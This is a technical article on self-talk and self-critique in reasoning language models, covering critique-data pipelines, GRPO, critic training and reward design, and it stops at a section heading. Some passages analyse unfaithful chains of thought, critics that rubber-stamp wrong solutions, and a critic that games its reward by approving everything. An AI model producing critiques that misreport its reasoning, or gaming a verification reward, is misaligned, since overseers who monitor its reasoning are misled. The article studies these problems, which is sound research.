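# Self-talk and self-critique in reasoning models

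## The basic ideas behind actor, critic and self-talk

In research on large language models, self-talk is reasoning text in which one model alternates between working on a problem and judging its own work. For example, the model may write a line of algebra, comment on whether it is correct, and revise it if needed, all in one continuous text. Researchers divide this work into two roles. The actor produces reasoning steps and an answer, and the critic judges those steps in words. The phrase "self-talk reasoning models" comes from *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which turned written critiques into self-talk dialogues for training.

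When a reasoning model writes "wait, that's wrong", the remark might be mistaken, it might have no influence on the answer, or it might misdescribe whatever made the model change course. These possibilities are easy to overlook because self-talk looks a good deal like a person thinking aloud. Distinguishing them requires some terms, many of which come from the way such models learn.

### How a model learns to reason in text

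A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. When the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, those steps are its chain of thought. Each step becomes input for the steps after it. Self-critique could therefore help, because a sentence like "step two is wrong" also becomes input and can change what the model writes next, though this isn't guaranteed.

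Definitions of a reasoning model vary. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) gives a workable one, which counts a model if its developers used reinforcement learning to make it write long chains of thought, or if it learned from the outputs of another model trained that way. Learning from a stronger model's outputs is called distillation.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example texts and adjust its parameters to make those texts more probable. This imitation works well for teaching a format, such as a critique after every step. But the training signal measures only resemblance to the examples, so a model can learn to write text that sounds like a critique without learning to judge the steps well.

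Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from the model's own attempts. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of the method, in which a rule-based checker compares each output with a reference and returns a numerical reward. For a mathematics problem, the checker might compare the final answer with an answer key, and for a programming problem it runs test cases. In the basic version, nothing grades the reasoning that leads to the output.

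The reward still has to become a change in the model. A common algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model samples a group of G answers, and the checker gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each answer, meaning how much better it did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

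In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used a group of 16 answers per question. If four answers are right and earn 1, and twelve are wrong and earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the four right answers more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards don't show which answers to prefer.

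The full objective adds two brakes. Write ρᵢ for the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. GRPO maximises the average, over questions, of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta D_{KL}$$

The clip removes any benefit from moving an answer's probability far outside a set range in one update. The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

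When only the final answer earns reward, every token in the solution, including any self-talk, gets the same advantage. If a solution falsely claims that step two is wrong but still reaches the right result, training reinforces that false critique. It also discourages a sound critique when the solution fails. Over very many samples, training should favor useful critiques, but the signal about any single one is weak.

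### Three tasks, and one player or two

Xi and colleagues split the work into three tasks. Call the question x. The actor, a model with parameters θ, writes a response y, containing both reasoning and an answer. The critic, with parameters φ, reads the question and the response and writes a critique c. The actor then reads all three and writes a refinement y′:

$$y = \pi_\theta(x), \qquad c = \pi_\phi(x, y), \qquad y' = \pi_\theta(x, y, c)$$

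One of their examples asks how many positive integers n make n² + 4n + 4 less than 20. The response rewrites the condition as (n + 2)² < 16 and ends with the answer 5. The critique marks the first step as correct and the rewriting as wrong, because the right-hand side should still be 20. The refinement fixes that line and reaches the correct answer, 2. Such a critique has two parts, a verdict (right or wrong) and a reason, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. The model can also skip the written critique and revise its response directly, y′ = π_θ(x, y). Xi and colleagues call this direct refinement and note that it also goes by "self-correction". That term is usually used more broadly, for any revision a model makes to its own answer without outside feedback, with or without a written critique.

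In the two-player setting, θ and φ belong to separate models, and the critic advises the actor. In the one-player setting, a single network is both actor and critic. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), for example, one model writes a reasoning step r₁, then a critique c₁ containing a written judgement and a score, then r₂, c₂ and so on until the last step gives the solution. A one-player system is not self-talk if the exchange is spread over several requests instead of running through one stream of reasoning, as when a user prompts one model separately for an answer, a critique and a revision.

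Whether the actor and critic are the same model affects what the critic can know. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, identifies circularity as the main difficulty of self-critique: if a model makes an error because it lacks some knowledge, it can't supply that knowledge as the critic. But sharing a network may also help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model to both answer and critique, expecting that any mistake the answering side "knows about" would then be available to the critiquing side.

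From here on, "critic" means the role that writes judgements in words. The term also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. In classical actor-critic reinforcement learning, the critic is a value function that estimates how much reward to expect from the current point on. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm before GRPO, uses this kind of critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that PPO's value model is often as large as the model being trained. GRPO drops the value model and uses the group's average reward as the baseline, which, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, avoids keeping an extra set of weights in memory. A model trained with GRPO therefore has no critic in the classical sense, though it may still criticise its own steps at length.

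### How researchers keep score

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly, usually with one attempt each. Pass@k is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Majority voting (Maj@K, or self-consistency) samples K answers and submits the most common one. The choice of measure affects the score. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company's o1 model scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, with one sample per problem and 83% with a majority vote among 64 samples.

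Comparing accuracy before and after self-correction shows only the net change. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) therefore count separately the problems that go from wrong to right and those that go from right to wrong. When they asked a Gemini model that had not yet been trained to self-correct to revise its answers to competition-style mathematics problems, it fixed 4.6% of the problems but spoiled 15.8%, so accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

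### From self-critiquing models to o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI did early work on model-written critiques with a different aim from today's. They wanted to help people supervise models on tasks that are hard to check. They fine-tuned models to criticise summaries and found that human reviewers who had these critiques spotted about 50% more flaws. Only the larger models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries. The researchers also collected the models' yes-or-no judgements on whether an answer had a flaw, and found no clear trend of the critiques catching up with those judgements as models grew. They took this to mean that large models still had relevant knowledge which they did not put into words.

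A year later, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) dropped the training. It prompted one model to answer, give feedback on the answer and revise it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks, but by only 0 to 0.2 points in mathematics, because the models could not tell when to revise. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on the mathematics solutions was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than five points.

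Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this weakness in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Some earlier successes had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Huang and colleagues removed that help and called the result intrinsic self-correction. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-review and to 89.0% after two. It had risen to 97.5% when the correct answer was used to decide when to stop.

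They raised two further objections that anyone making a later claim has to address. First, revision uses extra computation, so it should be compared with other ways of using that computation. Several copies of a GPT-3.5 model criticising one another scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. Second, a critique prompt can include instructions that the first prompt lacked. On one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, writing a sentence that contains a long list of given concepts, a fuller initial prompt scored 81.8 without any revision, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

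The models discussed so far had not been trained to check their own reasoning. Such training soon changed the results. In September 2024, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning on pairs of attempts, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second. Their model had lost 11.2 points when it revised its answers, and after this training it gained 4.4. The same month, OpenAI presented o1 and attributed its ability to recognise and correct mistakes in its chain of thought to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1 and R1-Zero. R1-Zero started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning and was rewarded only for correct answers and format. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to check its work and change its approach, as in the much-quoted "aha moment".

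These models tend to repeat certain words as they reason. *Pensez* (2025), a paper on a French-English reasoning model, reports 2,504 instances of "wait" and 566 of "alternatively" in the output of the DeepSeek model it used for comparison. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) trace "wait" mostly to training data and only rarely to reinforcement learning.

Even simple prompted self-correction now looks better than it did in 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked newer models from Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google to revise their answers without outside feedback. Pooled across models, revision helped on every benchmark. It helped most on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, where it removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority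 vote, so Huang's point about computation still applies to these gains. For models that already reason at length, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that another round of self-correction helps little, plausibly because much of the checking already happens in the chain of thought.

### Correct, effective and faithful critiques

A rise in accuracy does not show what the written critiques contributed to it. Critiques have three properties that should be judged separately. A critique is correct if its verdict on the step or answer is right, even if the reason given is poor. It is effective if it changes what the model does next. It is faithful if it reports the evaluation that the model actually made and acted on. OpenAI relied on faithfulness when it announced o1 and proposed monitoring the hidden chain of thought to "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

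Each property can hold without the others. In the invented cases below, the question is 17 × 24, and the right answer is 408.

| Mismatch | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Correct but not effective | The model has 398, writes "that is wrong", and still submits 398. |
| Effective but not correct | The model has 408, writes "that is wrong, I dropped a carry", and changes it to 418. |
| Correct but not faithful | The model writes "408 is right, since 340 + 68 = 408", but accepted the number only because it matched a hint in the prompt. |
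| Faithful but not correct | The model's internal evaluation rates 408 as too high, and it writes "408 is too high". |
| Effective but not faithful | The model rejects 398 because it clashes with the hint, writes "I dropped a carry" instead, and that sentence sends it back to redo the sum. |
| Faithful but not effective | The model has already settled on 408, writes "this is right", and would submit 408 with the sentence deleted. |

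The three also require different evidence. A researcher needs only an answer key to check a verdict on a final answer. To test whether a critique is effective, the researcher must delete or reverse it and see whether the answer changes. Faithfulness is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence about the model's evaluation from outside the critique, such as the network's internal activations or a hint that the researcher planted and the critique omits.

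## Making self-talk training data from written critiques

To teach self-talk by imitation, developers need example texts that alternate between solving and judging. Xi and colleagues collected written critiques of finished solutions, using a procedure they call AutoMathCritique, and then worked such critiques into the solutions to form one continuous dialogue. Most of their paper is about the critiques and the separate critic model they trained on them. The self-talk model appears near the end as a preliminary exploration.

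### Collecting the critiques

Training a critic requires flawed solutions. Xi's team took questions from the training sets of GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (high-school competition problems). Their actor, Meta's small open model Llama3-8B, already did well on these questions, which made errors surprisingly hard to get, so the team used three methods to obtain them.

One way to get wrong solutions was to sample answers until one was wrong. These errors are natural, but nothing indicates where they begin. Another was to take a correct solution and regenerate the steps after some point at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random. Any error then probably begins after that point. The last was to have the model insert an error into a correct solution on purpose. The prompt listed common reasoning errors with examples, and the model added one and continued reasoning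 to a final answer. It had up to 16 attempts to reach a wrong answer. These errors are artificial, but the researchers know exactly where they are.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the critiques. It either read the whole solution and named the first wrong step, or went through step by step and stopped at the first error. It also received help, which depended on where the flawed solution came from:

| Source of the flawed solution | Help given to GPT-4o |
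|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A correct reference solution |
| Regeneration from a chosen step | A reference solution and the likely starting point of the error |
| Deliberately inserted mistake | The exact location of the mistake and a description of it |

GPT-4o critiqued correct solutions without help, and the team kept a critique only if GPT-4o approved every step. If it objected to a step, either the objection was mistaken or the solution had reached the right answer by bad reasoning, and the team discarded both cases. This is a safe choice, but it means the critic never trains on a solution that is right by luck.

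The last stage filters the critiques. The actor reads the question, the flawed solution and the critique, then writes ten refinements. The critique is kept if more than 30% of the refinements (at least four) reach the right answer. The team rejected a laxer filter that required only one success, because the actor sometimes ignores the critique and solves the problem from its own knowledge.

The stricter threshold rejects many more useless critiques when the problem is hard for the actor. Suppose the actor has a 0.2 probability of solving a problem on each attempt, and a useless critique doesn't change that. At least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so the lax filter would usually keep the critique. The stricter filter, which requires at least four successes, would keep it only about 12% of the time. But if the actor's probability is 0.5, a useless critique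 passes even the stricter filter about 83% of the time. The filter is weak on easy questions because it measures how often refinement succeeds with the critique, rather than how much the critique improves the success rate.

After filtering, 76,321 critiques remained, split almost evenly between GSM8K and MATH. Crowd workers checked five random samples of 100 and judged 1.2% of those critiques to be low quality.

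### One problem, from critique to self-talk

In the earlier example, the inequality n² + 4n + 4 < 20, step 2 of the response wrongly changed the bound to 16, and the response counted five positive solutions. The critique identified the error in step 2, and the refinement restored the 20 and found two solutions. Two is correct, because (n + 2)² is 9 for n = 1, 16 for n = 2 and 25 for n = 3. The critique is also right about step 2, but that error doesn't explain the answer 5. If (n + 2)² had to be less than 16, only n = 1 would qualify, and the answer would be 1. The response must contain another error after step 2, which the critique doesn't mention because it stops at the first one. The refinement is unaffected because it redoes everything from step 2 onwards. But the critique only partly explains why the answer was wrong, and the filter can't detect this.

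Self-talk-via-critique turns such material into one stream in three steps:

1. Insert each comment into the solution after the step it concerns.
2. If a comment identifies an error, have the actor rewrite the solution from the first wrong step onwards. The critic judges the rewritten part, and its comments go in too. Repeat until the critic finds no more errors.
3. Have a language model smooth the text by adding transitions, and keep the result only if its final answer is correct.

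Solutions without errors skip the second step. In the inequality, the chain after insertion contains step 1 with an approval and step 2 with an objection. The actor then continues from step 2 with the bound corrected to 20. After smoothing, the result might read like this invented version:

> The question requires n² + 4n + 4 < 20. The left side is a perfect square, so (n + 2)² < 16. Wait, factoring the left side shouldn't change the right side, so (n + 2)² < 20. That looks right. Since 4² = 16 and 5² = 25, n + 2 can be at most 4, and n can be at most 2. The positive integers are 1 and 2, so the answer is 2.

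A model wrote the flawed step in this text, a critic commented on it after the whole solution was finished, and an editing pass added the connecting words that make the correction seem to happen mid-thought. A model trained on this text learns to put "wait" where an editor would.

In the finished chains, each comment directly follows the step it concerns, and every objection leads to a rewrite that eventually reaches the right answer. A real solver may notice an error ten steps late or miss it entirely, and these chains give the model little practice with either case. An objection to a sound step can also stay in the data if the rewrite still reaches the right answer, because the final check covers only the answer. Imitation also makes the whole text more probable, so the model practises writing flawed steps such as "< 16" unless developers exclude them from the training signal.

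### How the self-talk model performed

Xi and colleagues made 4,000 self-talk examples from the MATH training questions and fine-tuned the base version of Llama3-8B on them. They compared the result with two alternatives. The first alternative was a model trained to revise its whole answer, using the question, the old answer and the new answer, with the critiques taken out. The other was an actor with a separate critic to advise it at test time. The scores are percentages on the MATH test problems:

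| Method | Accuracy | Maj@5 | Maj@10 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer self-correction | 21.08 | 20.56 | 30.90 | 46.64 |
| Self-talk | 24.90 | 28.44 | 31.28 | 54.48 |
| Separate critic | 27.22 | 32.24 | 35.92 | 58.86 |

With one answer per problem, self-talk beats whole-answer self-correction by 3.8 points, or 191 of the 5,000 test problems. The choice of test questions cannot explain a gap that large. With a majority vote among ten answers, the lead shrinks to 0.4 points, and the separate critic still scores well above both.

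A more serious reason for caution is that the choice of training questions seems to have affected the scores about as much as the choice of method did. The paper also reports results for the same two alternatives after training on GSM8K and MATH together. On the MATH test, self-correction then scored 24.2 and the separate critic 24.3. Leaving out GSM8K seems to have lowered one score by about three points and raised the other by about three. Self-talk leads the self-correction model trained on both collections by only 0.7 points.

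The experiment shows that a small model can learn to alternate between solving and judging from only a few thousand examples, without giving worse answers. But the critiques may not have caused the gain, because the self-talk examples differ from the self-correction examples in several ways. They comment on individual steps, contain more text, and restart from the wrong step instead of from the beginning. To isolate the effect of the critiques, researchers would need to train another model on the same chains with the comments deleted or shuffled. They would also need to count how many of the model's own objections at test time were right. The model solves only a quarter of the problems, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the result is weak evidence about whether a much stronger reasoning model that already checks its work would benefit from similar examples.

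### Did the actor absorb the critic?

The same critic produced a larger gain when the team used it during the actor's training. The actor answers each training question several times, and the team checks the answers against a key. Correct answers go into a new training set. For the wrong ones, the critic writes critiques, the actor refines its solutions, and the correct refinements join the set. The team runs this cycle three times, each time fine-tuning the original actor on the enlarged set. Without a critic, this kind of self-training tends to collect many solutions to easy questions and very few to hard ones. Critiques help the actor solve some of the hard ones.

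On MATH, an actor with ordinary fine-tuning scored 17.2% alone and 24.3% with a critic at test time. Self-training without the critic gave scores of 20.2% and 27.0%, while self-training with the critic gave 31.3% and 31.4%. The test-time critic therefore added about seven points in the first two cases but almost nothing after self-training with the critic. The pattern on GSM8K was similar, with the actor trained this way scoring 75.5% alone and 75.8% with the critic. Xi and colleagues suggest that training had distilled the critic into the actor.

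That reading is plausible, but it depends on what "the critic" means. The new training examples pair a question with a refined solution and leave out the critique that led to it. So the actor practised solutions that the critic had helped to find, but the experiment didn't test whether the actor became any better at judging a solution.

The vanishing gain may also have another explanation. Whenever the critic helped fix an error on a training question, the corrected solution became training data. The mistakes the actor still makes are therefore probably of kinds this critic can't fix, in which case the critic would add little at test time even if the actor had learned nothing about criticism. Testing this would require having the trained actor judge solutions and comparing its judgments with the critic's. The gain also hadn't vanished entirely, since with a majority vote among five answers,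 the critic still raised the MATH score from 35.1% to 36.8%.

### Critic-CoT: one model, separate requests

Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, trained a single model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to solve problems, criticise its solutions and refine them, each in response to a separate prompt. The model finishes a solution, judges it step by step, and rewrites it from the first wrong step. This makes it a one-player system but not self-talk. One advantage is that the user can decide how many rounds of criticism to run.

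Zheng and colleagues collected wrong solutions that models had produced on their own, instead of planting errors. They kept a critique of a wrong solution if it found an error and the refinement then reached the right answer, and a critique of a correct solution if it found no error. Otherwise they sampled another critique, with up to 16 tries. Because one successful refinement was enough, their filter is close to the lax one that Xi's team rejected. When the researchers checked by hand 100 of the kept critiques of wrong solutions from each of GSM8K and MATH, 86% and 85% respectively identified both the first error and the reason for it.

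In the first stage of training, GPT-4-Turbo, another OpenAI model, wrote the critiques. In the second, the newly trained critic judged its own model's solutions, and GPT-4-Turbo was used only after repeated failures. This exposes the critic to the kind of mistakes it will have to judge in use, which may differ from planted errors.

On 500 MATH test problems, training raised the model's accuracy from 50.4% to 57.6% with no critique at test time. When the model also critiqued and refined its answers, accuracy fell to 53.4% after the first round and reached 57.8% after more rounds, one more problem solved than without critique. This looks much like Xi's result, in that nearly all the benefit of critique training appears before the model writes any critique. The critiques were more useful for choosing among answers. When the model discarded the solutions it judged wrong and took a majority vote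 among the rest of 512 samples, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 68.4%.

To check whether the gain came simply from learning mathematics from GPT-4-Turbo, the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on GPT-4-Turbo's correct solutions. It scored 48.0%, slightly lower than before the fine-tuning. This is decent evidence that critique data contains something that solutions lack, but the comparison is uneven because this control used one solution per problem, whereas the critique training used about 188,000 examples.

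In another of their experiments, a version trained to write only verdicts ("Step 1 is correct. Step 2 is incorrect.") and no reasoning judged 63.8% of the MATH solutions correctly, compared with 72.2% for the model that wrote out its analysis. Writing the analysis first seems to improve the verdict, which is a reason to keep full critiques in the training text instead of short labels.

### Critiques written with the answer in view

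Both recipes share a weakness because the critic learns to imitate error detection that another model did with extra information. Xi's team gave GPT-4o a reference solution or a description of the mistake when it criticised a flawed solution, but gave the critic trained on these critiques only the question and the solution it had to criticise.

To see what this does, add the help h to the question x, the solution y and the critique c. GPT-4o's critiques follow the distribution p(c | x, y, h), but training asks the critic to predict c from x and y alone. The best prediction it can make is an average over the kinds of help that might have accompanied that solution:

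$$\pi_\phi(c \mid x, y) = \sum_h p(h \mid x, y)\, p(c \mid x, y, h)$$

This is harmless in the inequality example, because anyone who reads step 2 carefully can see that 20 has become 16. The critic can therefore recover the relevant help by itself, and the average reduces to the right critique. But if finding the error required solving a problem the critic can't solve, it could only learn how often critiques of such solutions contain an objection, roughly where the objection tends to fall, and how confident it sounds, so its critiques would look expert but be partly guesswork.

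The scores of Xi's 8B critic fit this account rather well. On GSM8K, the critic gave the right verdict on 79.4% of solutions. The actor was right 54.8% of the time, so approving every solution would have scored only about 55%, which suggests that the critic had learned to detect errors. On the harder MATH problems, the critic gave the right verdict on 75.7% of solutions, but the actor solved only 17.2%. Rejecting every solution would therefore have been more accurate, at about 83%, assuming the verdicts concern the same solutions. The critic's comments still helped the actor raise its overall score on MATH.

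Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that when a strong 72-billion-parameter model critiqued solutions without a reference solution, it often "rubber-stamped" wrong ones, approving their flawed steps. They also tried planting errors in correct solutions and asking the model to criticise the result, with limited success. So they gave the model a correct solution to study before it wrote each critique, and withheld that solution when they trained the model on the critiques.

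Tang and colleagues saw the reference answer leaking into some critiques, which approved every intermediate step and then rejected the final answer because it didn't match. A reader without the reference could learn nothing from such a critique except to reject answers for no visible reason. To remove these cases, they had the model check whether the correction at the end of each critique was fully valid, and discarded the critique if it wasn't. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed. The rate was 92% for GSM8K problems but 27% for olympiad problems, so good examples were scarcest where a critic would need them most. The check can also miss critiques whose correction is valid but whose objection depends on knowing the answer.

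Even so, some real skill carried over. The trained model worked without a reference solution, and the share of problems it got right after criticising a given solution rose from 39.7% to 50.0% when all the solutions were wrong. The share rose from 57.7% to 62.1% on an even mix of right and wrong solutions, which a habit of objecting wouldn't easily explain. However, it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9% when the solutions came from the original model itself, which is the case closest to self-talk.

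Zheng and colleagues went further in hiding the help. For wrong MATH solutions in the first stage, they gave GPT-4-Turbo a reference solution and a hint that there could be a mistake. For correct ones, they gave it a hint that every step was right. They then had GPT-4-Turbo edit the critiques to remove phrases like "According to the reference". The edited critiques look as if they were written without help, but their verdicts still depend on the reference solutions and hints.

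In one of their experiments, a model trained only on first-stage MATH data flagged 94% of the wrong solutions, but more than a third of the solutions it flagged were correct. When it refined its answers, accuracy fell from 53.2% to 41.2%. The hints may not be the main cause, because nearly 98% of those training examples were critiques of wrong solutions, and a model could learn from that alone to object to everything. Adding the second stage, in which the model mostly wrote its own critiques without hints, prevented this drop.

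Recent work on self-distillation offers a partial analogy. One model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a verified solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training a small student this way cut its average response from 3,900 tokens to 2,500 and lowered its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 14.8% to about 9.4%. The usual explanation is that a teacher that has seen the solution is less likely to use words like "wait". Training students to move away from the teacher's probabilities instead made responses longer and raised scores sharply, even when the teacher had seen the solution to an unrelated problem.

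These experiments involve no written critiques, so they don't show that Xi's critic was affected in the same way. But they suggest a problem that checking critiques for correctness would miss. A critic that already has the error's location can go straight to it, and its text leaves out the searching that an unaided critic would have to do.

Seeing the solution also doesn't always help a model choose better ways to continue after an error. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that it raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% at 1.7 billion parameters, but gave no reliable gain at 4 and 8 billion. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this literature, describes the help as a mixture of real understanding of the problem and a shortcut tied to one answer. One remedy it covers is to show the teacher only the criteria for a good answer, so that several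 lines of reasoning can qualify.

A more direct remedy for critiques is to test the critic without help and reward it for what its critiques achieve. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with critiques written using the results of running code, then adds this kind of reward-based training.

### Rewriting borrowed knowledge as inference

Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) faced a more severe form of the same problem in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*. Their model acts over many steps, for instance as a customer-service agent that talks to users and edits a database. One network plays every role, including the critic, which predicts in words what will happen after an action and judges whether the action was good.

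To make a training target, the researchers show the model what happened next, such as the customer's reply, before it writes its evaluation. They then train the critic to produce the same evaluation before the event. A reasoning model's chain of thought will mention the reply, which the critic won't have seen, so the researchers ask the model to revise its reasoning. Where the original cites a future event or the final score as a fact, the new version should "say that you believe it will happen" and infer it from what was already known. Similarly, when a critique leads the actor to a better action, the model rewrites the actor's reasoning as if that action had been its first attempt.

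This goes further than deleting "According to the reference", since the rewritten text has to supply a reason in place of the one it removes. In one example, an agent is about to change an order that the rules allow it to change only once. The critic foresees that a later request from the customer will fail, and the revised action is to ask first whether anything else needs changing. A critic could have worked that out from the rules. In other cases, the conversation so far may contain no sign of what happened next, but the rewriting prompt still requires an inference. The resulting argument is written after its conclusion is known. It may be useful as training text, but it doesn't describe how its author reached the judgement, and only separate tests can show whether a model trained on it produces faithful critiques.

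Unlike a customer's next message, which no critic can know before it arrives, the error in a proof is already on the page, so a sufficiently able critic could find it without the reference solution. The gap for Xi's critic is therefore one of ability, and a stronger model might close it.

Hong and colleagues tested whether their critic had learned to predict success. They had another model convert each critique into a probability of success and compared these probabilities with the outcomes of 100 new customer-service conversations. Critiques from the untrained model accounted for 18% of the variation in outcomes on retail tasks, and those from the trained critic for 33%. On airline tasks, which the critic had never trained on, the figures were 14% and 26%. So training on critiques written with knowledge of the outcome can make a model somewhat better at predicting outcomes, at least when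 the task unfolds over many steps. On single-step mathematics problems, the larger of the two models they trained did no better with this method than with ordinary reinforcement learning, scoring 72.7% compared with 73.4% for PPO. The prediction test also doesn't show whether the rewritten reasons are right, since a critic can correctly predict failure but give the wrong reason for it.

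## Rewarding the critique in reinforcement learning

A critic trained only by imitation copies judgements that another model reached with help the critic doesn't have. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the critic works from only the question and the solution, and is rewarded for judging correctly. But the usual training sets for mathematics contain final answers and no labels for the steps, so they don't directly show whether the critic judged a step correctly.

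The common workaround is to have the critique include a verdict that can be checked against the answer key. If the correct answer is 2 and the model answered 5, the verdict "this is correct" is wrong and earns no reward. The reason for the verdict and any comments on earlier steps still have no labels. They receive the same reward as the verdict, much as reasoning steps receive the reward for a final answer.

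### A reward for each message

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, built SPOC, a system based on this idea. Their model writes a complete solution, then a short verification that ends in Yes or No. If the verdict is No, the model writes a new solution without being prompted and verifies that too; otherwise the response ends. In this form of self-talk, the model judges whole solutions.

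Models don't write this way by default, so Zhao's team at Meta first trained the model to imitate examples. To make them, the team sampled several solutions to each question from the model, showed it a correct solution next to another one, and asked it to explain any error in at most two sentences. The wrong solutions stayed in the examples as context, but the team didn't train the model to reproduce them. The team then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each message. A solution can earn 1 if its answer matches the key, and a verification can earn 1 if its Yes or No is right.

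The team treats the actor and critic as two players in a game, although one network plays both roles. It compares three reward tables. Each cell below gives the actor's reward and then the critic's.

| Solution | Verdict | Corr | Last | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (Yes) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Right | Wrong (No) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Wrong | Right (No) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong (Yes) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

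Last and All also require the final solution in the response to be right before they pay anything.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Under Corr, the critic gets 1 for a right verdict whatever the solution was, and the actor gets 1 for a right solution whatever the verdict. Each does better by being right, so the only equilibrium is the one in which both are right. Under Last, the critic gets nothing whether its verdict is right or wrong. Under All, it gets 1 whether it approves or rejects a right solution. Last and All therefore each have a second equilibrium, in which the actor is right and the critic is wrong, because the critic would not get a higher reward by changing its verdict.

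The argument assumes that players can be right whenever they choose. A real critic often can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and then its best policy under Corr is to give the verdict that is more likely to be correct. If the actor is right 77% of the time, a critic that always writes Yes receives 77% of the available reward.

Something close to this happened with the larger model. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the first solutions of the trained Llama-3.1-70B were right 385 times. The critic approved all 385, but it also approved 100 of the 115 wrong ones. Its verdicts were right 80% of the time, three points more than if it had approved every solution. The 8B model's first solutions were right only 59% of the time, so its critic had more to gain by rejecting solutions. It rejected 135 of 205 wrong solutions and 29 of 295 right ones.

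SPOC raised accuracy considerably for both models. By default it uses an algorithm called RAFT, which samples several responses to each question and fine-tunes the model on the best one. The most useful comparison is therefore with RAFT alone. These are the MATH500 scores in percent:

| Model | Untrained | RAFT alone | SPOC, first solution | SPOC, after second solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.2 | 55.2 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
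| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.8 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 77.4 |

The total gains are 8.8 and 11.6 points, of which RAFT alone accounts for 3.0 and 8.4. Most of SPOC's gain also appears in the first solution, before the model has verified anything. When the 8B model wrote a second solution, it corrected 18 wrong answers and made 8 correct ones wrong. The 2024 AIME set (AIME24) has 30 problems, so the reported gains of 3.3 and 6.7 points amount to one more problem solved by the 8B model and two more by the 70B.

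For models that already reason at length, the benefit is doubtful. With a different training algorithm, SPOC raised the MATH500 score of an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 62.6% to 87.2%. But the same model without SPOC scores 88.9% with DeepSeek's own tokenizer and chat format, so the training seems mostly to have fixed a formatting mismatch. The 70B version scored 76.7% on AIME24, against 65.9% for its properly formatted baseline, a difference of about three problems.

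A reward for each message also doesn't score the self-talk inside a message separately. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model must find the first term of a geometric sequence ending in 2009. It keeps stating that 2009 is prime (it is 7² × 41), and between these statements it keeps writing that it needs to reconsider. Those remarks are critiques in the ordinary sense, but they are part of a solution message, so they share the solution's reward and nothing checks them.

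### Sending the reward to the critique tokens

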